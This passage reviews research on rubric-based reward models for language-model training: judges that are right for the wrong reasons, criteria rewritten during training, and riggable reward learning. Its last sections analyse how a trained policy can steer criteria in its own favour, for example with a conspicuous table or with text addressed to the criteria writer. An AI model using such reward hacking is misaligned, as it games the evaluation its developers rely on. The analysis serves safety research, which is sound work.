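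Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection in which human annotators explained their preferences. Training on the winner alone raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, while the share of reference reasons that the judge mentioned fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. The full method raised accuracy to 77.7% and the share of reasons mentioned to 79.6%.

These results fit the idea that a judge picks a winner and then makes up reasons, but they could also have more ordinary explanations, such as the judge writing less. Under the winner-only reward, the average number of differences it listed fell from 3.2 to 2.5, a drop of 22%, and its recall of the reference reasons fell by 21%. Shorter lists of the same quality would lower recall by about as much. The two averages may come from different pairs, so the match is only suggestive.

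Another explanation is that the reward depended only on which answer the judge picked, so two replies that picked the right answer received the same reward, however well they justified it. The judge might still compare the answers carefully while its written account of the comparison gets worse, or it might start choosing by appearance and write criteria to justify the choice. The drop in accuracy on RM-Bench is weak evidence for the second possibility.

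None of these comparisons tests whether hiding the answers helps. All five judges in the table learned from the same examples, in which the larger model wrote its criteria without seeing the answers, and they differ only in later training. A test would need a second set of examples, produced by the same model in the same four steps, but with the answers visible when it writes the criteria. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison. Their results do support rewarding a judge for its reasons.

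### Comparing judges' reasons with people's

A judge can easily be right for the wrong reasons, because there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares how models judge pairs of responses from HelpSteer3 with how they solve mathematics problems. The models rarely solved a mathematics problem correctly through faulty reasoning, since a faulty argument can lead to many different wrong answers. When they judged pairs, they often chose the right winner but gave a critique that did not match the human one.

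Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this in more detail. They had GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' explanations into separate points and drop the vague ones. Each of 19 judge models then gave five reasons and a verdict, and another model counted how many of the annotators' points those reasons covered. The best judge covered only about 40%.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that people preferred. The human annotator noted that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and o3 cited both faults. o3-mini counted the winning answer's heading, "Under 100 Characters", in its favor without checking the length, and none of its reasons matched the annotator's four points. Across the whole test, the two models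 had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones only about half as well as o3's did.

Wang and colleagues also trained judges with and without a reward for matching human reasons. Training on the winner alone lowered the share of human points recovered from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on a separate set of creative writing. Training on both the winner and human reasons raised the shares to 37% and 25%. Single-sided praise, their term for commending one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% of the judge's reasons to 62% under the winner-only reward. It almost disappeared when the judge also had to match human reasons.

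Wang and colleagues think this suggests that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. That is plausible, and "mentions ripples in a pond" would be an example of a criterion written this way. But when a judge isn't rewarded for its reasons, praise for the winner is also the easiest reason to write, even after a careful comparison, so the form of a reason doesn't show when the judge picked the winner.

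Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that a judge's verdict can differ from the one its reasons support. When they rewarded a judge only for matching human reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. If the written reasons had determined the verdict, improving them should have improved the verdicts without a separate reward.

Judges with better reasons seem to be more useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with the winner-only judge and another with the judge that had also learned from human reasons. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the first policy scored 62.0% and the second 69.1%. On the test's other difficult prompts, they scored 19.1% and 21.2%, a difference within the margin of error. But the second judge had learned from much more human information, so the gain doesn't prove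 that its verdicts followed from its reasons.

### Where the reference reasons come from

All these measurements depend on which reasons researchers treat as correct. Chen and colleagues took their training reasons from the larger model and kept only examples where it had picked the labelled winner. For the HelpSteer3 test, another model, Qwen3.7-Max, put together the reference reasons for pairs on which the annotators agreed. A low rate of spurious correctness therefore means that a judge gives the same reasons as a larger model would. The full method trains the judge to do that, so its 5.1% rate partly measures how well the judge learned to imitate the larger model.

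Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, defined spurious correctness as

$$\frac{\#\{\text{right winner, reasons that do not match}\}}{\#\{\text{right winner}\}}$$

and measured it for a wide range of judges. Two of their three test sets, RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, contain labels but no explanations, so they had Gemini-3-Pro write the missing reasons. Its instructions gave it the label and told it not to decide the winner itself, only to explain why the labelled answer was better. If the answers had no important differences, it was to explain how minor ones such as tone or formatting justified the label. On these two sets, then, the standard for good reasons is itself a defence of a choice already made.

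Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested it as a judge, it had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three sets, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%. It may well be an excellent judge, but its rates could also be low because it was comparing its own reasons with a reference it had written. People who repeated the matching for 53 pairs mostly agreed with it, which supports the matching but doesn't show whether the reference reasons were the real ones.

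The HelpSteer3 figures deserve more confidence because Gemini-3-Pro only combined explanations from several human annotators. But the annotators wrote those explanations after reading both answers, and may have already chosen a favourite. Lai and colleagues accept that there can be more than one good reason to prefer an answer, but say that strong models tend to agree with the reference reasons, which suggests the reasons are fairly objective. The agreement could equally arise because strong models explain preferences in similar ways.

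### Does it matter for the trained policy?

Lai and colleagues studied judges' reasons because two judges with similar accuracy had opposite effects in training. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were 74.7% and 74.1% accurate on HelpSteer3, but their rates of spurious correctness were 59.0% and 40.0%. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as judge improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, although reward rose in both cases.

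They then trained judges of two sizes, rewarding some just for picking the winner and others only if their reasons matched too. The table shows each judge's results on HelpSteer3 and the average score on eight tests of a policy trained with that judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
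| 8B, winner only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, winner and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, winner only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, winner and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Rewarding only the choice of winner raised the larger judge's spurious correctness by seven to nine points on all three test sets. For the smaller judge, spurious correctness fell by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on the other two. The decline that Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found therefore also appears here, but it is slight in the smaller judge. At both sizes, the judge that had to match the reference reasons produced the best policy.

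Lai and colleagues go further and argue that a judge's accuracy hardly predicts how good its policy will be. Across the six judges in the table and RRM-32B, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's score was 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test set. When they counted only verdicts that were right for matching reasons, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96.

That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. If we leave it out and recalculate from the published figures, the correlation for accuracy rises to between 0.65 and 0.81, and the correlation for the measure that also counts reasons falls to between 0.81 and 0.92. Checking the reasons still helps, but with only six judges the advantage is uncertain. RRM-32B may be the kind of judge that such a check should catch, since its accuracy did not predict what would happen in training. But the 14B judge's spurious correctness rose by seven points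 under the winner-only reward, and the policy trained with it did no worse than before.

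## What happens when criteria are drawn from the trained model's own answers?

Criteria fixed before training can miss faults that appear only while a policy trains, such as self-praise or an overview written in place of an answer. They can also miss smaller differences between answers. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric checks only whether the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they consider useful. Another adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which they consider true but irrelevant. Both get full marks, so the reward doesn't favor the more useful one.

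The obvious remedy is to keep writing new criteria from the policy's answers during training, but those criteria can reward mistakes. In the same example, a criterion based on the "useful" remark would reward a false claim, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

### New criteria before every update

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, starts from human-written criteria for each prompt, about 10 for general prompts and 18 for expert ones in science and mathematics. Each training step then works as follows:

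1. The current policy answers the prompt, and so does a comparison model, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from one step earlier.
2. Another model, o3-mini, reads eight pairs of answers, one from each source, together with the existing criteria. For each pair it lists differences that the criteria don't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Its instructions tell it to look out for reward hacking, and to base every criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge.
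3. A model merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the policy's answers against the human and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

OnlineRubrics' instructions for writing new criteria don't identify the better answer, so the criteria are label-blind. It scores all the policy's answers to a prompt against the same list, which makes their scores comparable, whereas the Open Rubric System writes a new rubric for each comparison.

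The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after training on the general prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers to open-ended prompts, and the figures are the percentage of comparisons won. The middle column adjusts for the AlpacaEval judge's preference for longer answers.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
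|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the untrained policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

OnlineRubrics beats human-written criteria alone by 7.6 to 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but only by 2.4 to 3.5 points after scores are adjusted for length. Much of the larger gain therefore seems to come from longer answers. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a fixed set of general requirements, taken from Viswanathan and colleagues, which they added to every prompt. This achieves most of the adjusted gain without anyone reading an answer. On Arena-Hard, however, OnlineRubrics beats the fixed requirements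 by 2 to 3 points.

Criteria drawn from single answers helped less than criteria drawn from pairs, which Rezaei and colleagues take as evidence for comparing answers in pairs. However, the single answers came from the untrained policy, so the writer of those criteria never saw what the policy produced during training. The smaller benefit could be due to this or to the lack of a comparison. A fairer test would draw criteria from single answers by the current policy, or from pairs of answers by the untrained one.

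Judging from the last two rows, the method doesn't seem to depend on isolating what training has changed. A policy changes very little in one step, so the differences between its answers and those from the previous step are mostly chance variation between samples. Yet pairs from consecutive steps were about as useful as pairs that contrast the trained policy with the untrained one. It may be enough for o3-mini to read current answers and look for anything that separates them.

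### When does another criterion help?

Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a mathematical result. They suppose that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete set of true criteria. The rubric contains some of these, the set $E$, and omits the others, the set $I$. With $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$, the true reward and the rubric's reward are

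$$U = \sum_{j \in E} w_j c_j + \sum_{j \in I} w_j c_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = \sum_{j \in E} w_j c_j.$$

The policy gradient is the direction in which training changes the model's parameters $\theta$. It equals $g_U = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, U]$ for the true reward, and $g_R$ is the same expression with $R$ in place of $U$. The proposition states that

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}\;\sum_{j \in I} |w_j|.$$

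The proof uses the fact that the two gradients differ only through the missing part of the reward, $U - R$. Subtracting the mean of $U - R$ doesn't change this difference, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the difference to the square root above times the standard deviation of $U - R$. That standard deviation can't exceed the total weight of the missing criteria, so each true criterion that moves from $I$ to $E$ lowers the limit on the error.

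This assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true set and has the right weight. Suppose people value scattering with a weight of 3 and an everyday comparison with a weight of 1, and the rubric contains only scattering. The missing weight is 1, and adding the comparison reduces it to 0. But suppose o3-mini instead adds "is under 80 words" with a weight of 2, and people don't care about length. The same argument then gives a limit based on 1 + 2 = 3, which is a weaker guarantee than the shorter rubric had.

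OnlineRubrics produces some doubtful criteria. In one example, a user has the chemical glyoxal in the lab and asks for an economical way to turn it into another compound. One new criterion is whether the answer considers production beyond laboratory scale, which the user never mentioned.

Even a true criterion can make the gradient worse, because the proposition only sets an upper limit on the error. Suppose people value detail and concision equally, the rubric includes neither, and every answer has exactly one of the two. The missing reward is then the same for all answers, so leaving it out causes no error. Adding only the criterion for detail halves the limit but introduces an error, because training starts to favour detailed answers although people like both kinds equally. Something similar may have happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where answers became more complete but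 less concise.

### Keeping the criteria that divide the answers

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, applied the idea to deep research, in which a model searches the web and scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. A rubric for such a report may need facts that the rubric's writer doesn't know, so before training, GPT-4.1 writes a first set of criteria from search results for each question. These criteria stay in place throughout training.

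At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's current answers to a question, including its search results, and writes a few new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the existing criteria miss, and negative ones penalise faults, such as copying passages word for word from a source to make citations look precise. GPT-4.1-mini then scores every answer on every criterion with 0, 0.5 or 1.

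To stop the list from growing forever, the system removes any non-permanent criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top. Removing criteria that don't separate the answers makes sense, because they contribute nothing to a GRPO update. The ranking is more questionable, because the spread of the scores shows how much a criterion will influence the next update, not whether it should. If four of eight answers meet a criterion, the standard deviation is 0.50, and if seven of eight do, it is 0.33. A word limit that splits the sky answers evenly would therefore outrank a criterion that only the answer with the wrong physics fails.

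The evolving criteria account for a modest part of the system's success. When Shao and colleagues trained with the permanent criteria alone, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than when they trained with both kinds. The gap widened as training went on, as one would expect if the permanent criteria became less useful as the policy improved. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the same average from 49.8 to 62.2 in the final run.

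The evolving criteria were also no more specific than the permanent ones. About 52% of them stated a definite fact that the answer should contain, compared with 56% of the permanent criteria and 22% of criteria written without a search. Searching seems to have made the criteria specific, whether GPT-4.1 or the policy did it.

A small case study in the appendix shows what evolving criteria can add. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. Qwen3-8B had no search tools, and the initial rubric asked only for a mention of the first paper on the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. In the run with evolving criteria, GPT-4.1 detected the code and wrote criteria penalizing irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than in the run with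 the fixed rubric. Nobody would list this kind of fault in advance, but with one question and a deliberately poor initial rubric, the study only illustrates the mechanism. A general requirement to write prose might have worked just as well.

### When newer counts as better

The rubric writers in OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu are separate models that training doesn't change. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), the policy also learns to write rubrics. Qwen3-8B answers prompts and writes rubrics under different instructions, training for 50 steps in each role before switching. The judge is a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and never changes.

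The rubric writer sees only the question, so it can't fit a criterion to the answer it is about to score. The policy's answers influence it through its reward. For a question $x$, a rubric $r$ and a pair of answers $y^+$ and $y^-$, the reward is

$$0.7\,[\,J(x,r,y^+) - J(x,r,y^-)\,] + 0.3\,F(r),$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and $F(r)$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. The writer therefore learns to produce rubrics that give $y^+$ a higher score than $y^-$.

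In the main run, $y^+$ is an answer from the current policy and $y^-$ is one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The current answer always counts as preferred, on the assumption that the policy improves with training. The default setting is described as mixing three ways of making pairs, but the results tables list the main run under this one alone. Nobody checks whether the newer answer is better. If the policy's answers have become shorter but no better, the writer is rewarded for criteria that favor brevity, which then strengthen the policy's incentive to be brief.

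After training, the policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained on rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7% for one trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1. All three used the same judge. The first policy's lead comes entirely from the two programming benchmarks. On the other ten, the three policies average 67.7%, 67.8% and 67.7%, recalculated from the published scores. Of the twelve, only AlpacaEval tests open-ended writing, where rubrics should matter most. The first policy scored 42.2% on it, while the other two scored 45.9% and 45.5%.

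We can test whether the loop itself helps by comparing it with a schedule that trains the rubric writer first and then freezes it while the policy trains. Li and colleagues tried both schedules with two other kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, the model guesses which question an answer was responding to and answers the guessed question, and this new answer counts as worse than the original. In the second, an answer written with a rubric in view counts as better than one written without it. The figures are averages over the twelve benchmarks.

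| Answer that counts as preferred | Writer trained first, then frozen | Writer and policy trained in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the real question, not the guessed one | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Answer written with a rubric | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| Current answer, not an earlier one | – | 69.3 |

With the same kind of pair, the loop added 0.6 or 0.3 points. How often the model switched roles made more difference. The average rose from 67.9% when it switched every 2 steps to 69.3% when it switched every 50, then fell to 68.7% at every 100.

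Other results suggest that scores on these benchmarks don't depend much on the rubrics. In one variant with a simpler reward, only 23% of the rubrics still had the required format by the end of training, and scoring with them identified the preferred answer on RewardBench 2 less often than with the main run's rubrics (37.9% against 46.0%). The policy still averaged 69.5%, slightly more than in the main run. Li and colleagues note that the variant with the best RewardBench 2 score never produced the best policy, and conclude that fixed benchmarks can't measure how well rubrics adapt to a changing policy. Much of the policy's score may also have little to do with the rubrics.

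Training made the criteria more concrete. When asked for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained rubric writer listed five steps to check, while the trained one put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144. This helps a small judge that can't follow the proof. However, the same model writes the rubric and answers the question, so when it gets a problem wrong, the rubric and the answer may contain the same mistake. A separate rubric writer would sometimes make different mistakes.

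Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. They measured how often all the answers to a prompt received the same reward, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them. The share was between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and rose to 44% by step 1,000. Average performance on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training. The rubrics did not keep up with the policy, although Li and colleagues had expected them to become sharper as it improved.

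Chen and colleagues use an even tighter loop. When the answers to a prompt vary but their scores are nearly the same, the system saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trains the writer to produce rubrics that widen the gap between them. The old rubric's scores therefore determine which answer counts as better, even though they barely differ. If the scores are exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule determines the order, and the writer learns to produce rubrics that favor an arbitrarily chosen answer. The resulting policy still averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, against 71.3 for EvoLM. The EvoLM scores match Li and colleagues' table to the decimal, so they probably come from there and not from a new run.

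### One model for answers and criteria

Unlike EvoLM, *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the rubric writer see the answers. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, then reads them alongside the existing criteria and writes four alternative sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the untrained model rejects criteria that are false, redundant, trivial or impossible to check, or that make unjustified demands about length or style. A larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores the answers against the remaining criteria.

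There are no preference labels, not even assumed ones. Apart from penalties for excessive length and similar faults, a set of criteria earns its reward from

$$\tilde{\rho} + r_{\text{valid}} + r_{\text{split}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of the set's criteria that pass the check, and $r_{\text{split}}$ rewards criteria on which the answers differ. The remaining term, $\tilde{\rho}$, measures agreement as the correlation between the set's scores for the eight answers and the average scores from the other sets. Negative correlations count as zero, and the term is reduced if some criteria failed the check. The set with the highest agreement can add its criteria to a memory of up to ten criteria per prompt, which the system reuses when it returns to that prompt.

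Agreement among the four sets of criteria is weak evidence that they are right, because one model wrote them all after reading the same answers. If that model tends to prefer confident answers, all four sets may reward confidence. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't establish correctness.

They trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science, and compared several sources of criteria. The first two columns below show the 8-billion-parameter model's results on medical tests. The other columns show averages over five benchmarks for that model and a 14-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

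| Source of criteria | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | Average, 8B | Average, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | 38.89 | 52.95 | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Current answers, read by a separate untrained model of the same size | 39.53 | 51.73 | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Current answers, read by GPT-4.1 | 42.25 | 52.92 | – | – |
| Current answers, read by the policy, with no reward for its criteria | 41.58 | 49.93 | – | – |
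| EvoRubric | 45.13 | 53.75 | 56.28 | 61.13 |

In the second row, which may be the most informative, a separate model of the same size read the policy's current answers and wrote criteria from them throughout training. This improved the averages by only 0.3 and 0.02 points over fixed criteria. Evidently the writer must not only read current answers but also be good at turning them into criteria, either because it is a stronger model or because it has trained for the task. OnlineRubrics may have done better partly because its criteria writer, o3-mini, is a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter policy it wrote for.

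EvoRubric's own gains are larger but uneven. It beat fixed criteria by 6.2 points on HealthBench. The medical training prompts also came from HealthBench, but they were not the ones used in the test. On LLMEval-Med, it beat fixed criteria by 0.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation between its training runs.

The check by the frozen model proved essential, though it only slowed the growth in invalid criteria. Three annotators examined the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts. With the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the data to 5.1% after the fourth. Without it, the share rose from 12.1% to 39.1%, and the policy's score on LLMEval-Med fell to 47.81, below its pre-training score of 49.25.

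### Tests from outside the loop

All of these systems were also tested by measures other than their own criteria, but the strength of that evidence varies. Rezaei and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics by scoring the policy's answers to held-out prompts against human-written criteria. On the general prompts, the policy scored 61.0 after training with human criteria alone and between 62.7 and 63.2 after training with OnlineRubrics. The human-written criteria were independent of the training loop, but the scorer, GPT-4.1-mini, was also the judge during training. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had no part in training, judged the trained policy better than the original in 62.2% of cases when training used human criteria alone and in about 68% when it used OnlineRubrics.

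The gains were smallest on tests with an answer key, which leave the least room for a judge's tastes. After training on the expert prompts, OnlineRubrics scored 37.6% to 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 36.2% for human criteria alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 80.0% to 80.5%, compared with 79.9%. But these tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and rubrics are meant to improve other things as well.

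Li and colleagues also tested EvoLM's rubrics on pairs of research answers that GPT-4.1 had ranked using experts' criteria. With the trained writer's rubrics, the small judge ranked 58.4% of pairs the same way on HealthBench and 59.3% on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. With the untrained model's rubrics, it matched 53.0% and 57.2%, while random guessing would match 50%. Training therefore improved agreement with the experts' criteria, even though the writer learned only from the model's own answers, but the agreement remained modest.

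The benchmarks for DR Tulu use criteria that people wrote or checked, and judges that were not used in training. Shao and colleagues found that the version with the highest training reward did not always score best on these benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. They suspect that some versions had adapted to the training judge's preferences.

EvoRubric has the most independent tests. A model in the Claude family, which had no role in training, produced the scores in its table using each benchmark's own criteria. The three annotators also compared EvoRubric's answers with those of a policy trained on GPT-4.1's criteria, on 50 medical prompts and without knowing which was which. They preferred EvoRubric overall for 24 prompts and the other policy for 19, a margin that chance could easily produce. They found EvoRubric's answers more concise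 for 34 prompts and less concise for 7, but more complete for only 18 and less complete for 23.

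## Can the trained model steer criteria in its own favour?

When a model writes criteria after reading a policy's answers, each answer helps determine the criteria used to score it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well, so the policy can learn to write answers that lead to criteria favouring them.

### Two ways to raise a score

With a fixed rubric $C$, the reward for an answer $y$ is $r(y, C)$. The policy can raise it only by meeting the criteria better or by persuading the judge that it has. If the writer first reads $y$ and a comparison answer $y'$, the rubric depends on both, and the reward becomes $r(y, C(y, y'))$. Let $C_0$ be the rubric that the same writer would have produced without seeing $y$, for example from two other answers to the prompt. Then

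$$r(y, C(y,y')) = \underbrace{r(y, C_0)}_{\text{score by a standard } y \text{ did not affect}} + \underbrace{r(y, C(y,y')) - r(y, C_0)}_{\text{gain from changing the standard}}.$$

The training algorithm receives only the total score. Answers vary by chance, and if some happen to lead to criteria that favour them, GRPO makes those answers more likely. This can happen without the policy having any intention to influence the criteria or any information about how they are written.

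The second term can be legitimate. For example, if an answer about the sky includes a home experiment, it matters whether the experiment is safe, but nobody would include that criterion in a rubric for answers without an experiment. The term is a problem when the gain corresponds to nothing people value.

How much an answer can gain by steering the criteria depends on whether other answers share its rubric. In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, all answers to a prompt are scored against one list. GRPO subtracts the mean score, which removes any gain that all the answers share, so an answer benefits only from criteria on which it scores better than the others. In the Open Rubric System, the judge writes new criteria for every comparison, so an answer keeps the whole gain.

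It also matters when an answer influences the criteria, because GRPO rewards an answer only for its score in the current step. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different system from EvoRubric, the rubric writer sees only the question, but it trains alongside the policy so that its rubrics remain informative as the policy changes. The policy's answers therefore influence later rubrics and may make them worse, but GRPO doesn't reward any answer for that influence. In Guan and colleagues' EvoRubric, an answer can benefit immediately, because half of the score for evolving criteria comes from criteria just written with the current answers in view.

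### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed this kind of problem before rubric rewards became common. It considers an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. Let $h$ be the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ be the probability that the learning process $\rho$ gives to reward function $R$ after that history. Let $\mu$ be the environment, meaning the facts that the agent's actions cannot change.

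A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ links reward functions to the environment alone, so that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions can then affect what it finds out about the right reward function, but they can't affect which one is right. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable. This means that the expected reward function,

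$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows, from any point in the history onwards. If the agent can shift this expectation, the process is riggable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the reply as final. A banker's career gives a reward of 10 and a doctor's a reward of 1. Which kind of learning process this is depends on what the parents would say:

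| What the parents would say | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the answer was settled before the child asked either one. If their replies are independent, the choice of parent makes no difference on average, but it decides the career whenever they disagree. When they disagree, a child who knows what each will say can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

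A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 point available from asking the father. Yet asking the mother is the worse choice by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce such behaviour once the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

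They also ran simulations in which the agent learned by trial and error on a small grid. In one, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent learned to ask neither and go straight for the money, because the two careers counted as equally likely until it asked. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

For rubrics, the reward function is the list of criteria, and the policy's answer corresponds to the child's question. Prompt-only criteria are uninfluenceable because no answer can change them. Pair-conditioned criteria are riggable if changing the policy changes the criteria on average, and developers use them during training so that the criteria will change with the policy.

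A rubric can also reward an answer that is worse by every standard. In this invented example, one answer tries to explain the physics of the sky and gets it half right. Another avoids the physics and is slightly harder to read. The rubric's writer gives "gets the physics right" a weight of 3, but applies it only to answers that attempt the physics. Two readability criteria, each with a weight of 1, always apply.

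| | Score if the rubric includes physics | Score if it doesn't | Score the answer actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-right physics, fully readable | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| No physics, slightly less readable | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The evasive answer is worse under either rubric and still earns more.

DR Tulu is a mixed case. A relevant fact that the policy's search turns up is true whichever answer found it, so a criterion that requires it reflects something learned about the world. But the evolving criteria can draw only on what the policy looked up, so a policy that never searches for awkward facts will face fewer criteria about them. The permanent criteria limit this problem because they come from a separate search before training.

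### A conspicuous feature

The scoring formula of the Open Rubric System shows how a new criterion can turn a loss into a win. Say that the judge compares an answer with the anchor on correctness, with a weight of 3, and clarity, with a weight of 1. The answer is somewhat less correct, which earns a mark of −1, and equally clear, which earns 0. Its score is

$$\frac{3 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 0}{3 + 1} = -0.75.$$

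Now the policy adds something conspicuous that nobody requested, such as an elaborate summary table. The judge lists the table among the decisive differences, writes a criterion for it with a weight of 2, and gives the answer the top mark of 2. The score becomes

$$\frac{3 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 2}{3 + 1 + 2} \approx 0.17.$$

The answer is as inaccurate as before, but it now beats the anchor. Under the original two criteria, the table would have made no difference.

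More generally, if an answer has a score of $s$ on criteria with a total weight of $W$, a new criterion with weight $w$ and mark $v$ changes its score to

$$\frac{Ws + wv}{W + w}.$$

This is higher than $s$ whenever $v$ is. A losing answer therefore gains from almost any added criterion, even one on which the two answers are equal. For example, a criterion with a weight of 1 and a mark of 0 would raise a score of −0.75 to −0.60.

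GRPO can amplify such a gain. If 14 answers each score −0.75 against the same anchor and a 15th, identical except for the table, scores 0.17, then with the anchor itself left out of the calculation, the 15th gets an advantage of about 3.7 and the others get about −0.27 each.

Jia and colleagues built in some protection. If the judge treats the inaccuracy as a red line, the mark for correctness is −100 instead of −1, and no table can make up for that. The general guideline for writing criteria also stays fixed while the policy trains. Finally, the full reward adds the results of checks by a program, such as whether the answer obeys a word limit:

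$$R(x, y) = s(y, \text{anchor}) + \gamma \sum_{c} \phi_c(y).$$

Each check $\phi_c$ is 1 if the answer passes and −1 if it fails, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the checks. The checks come from the prompt, so an answer can't change them. But they cover only what a program can verify, and an error the judge considers minor won't trigger a red line.

Jia and colleagues report that their policy expressed stronger opinions and more emotion after training than a policy trained with a conventional reward model. They welcome this as the emergence of a distinct personality. The change may well be an improvement, since evasive answers are often unhelpful. But a judge looking for decisive differences would also readily notice these traits, so the change could be a mild case of steering. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

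An answer might also contain text addressed to the criteria writer. Jia and colleagues leave defences against this, and automatic monitoring for drift in the rubrics, to future work.

### Faults that leave no trace

A policy can also benefit when the judge leaves out a criterion. If two answers both make the false claim that the sky reflects the sea, a judge that bases its criteria on the differences between them has no reason to write one about that claim. The Open Rubric System's red lines don't help, because they decide a comparison only if one answer crosses the line and the other doesn't.

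The loss is smaller than it may seem, because GRPO also learns nothing from a fixed criterion that every answer fails. It subtracts the same low mark from all of them. Once one answer gets the physics right, a fixed criterion rewards it automatically, while a pair-conditioned one does so only if the judge notices the difference and prefers the correct answer. A developer can also see from a fixed rubric that every answer is failing one of its items, but a missing criterion leaves no failing score to notice.

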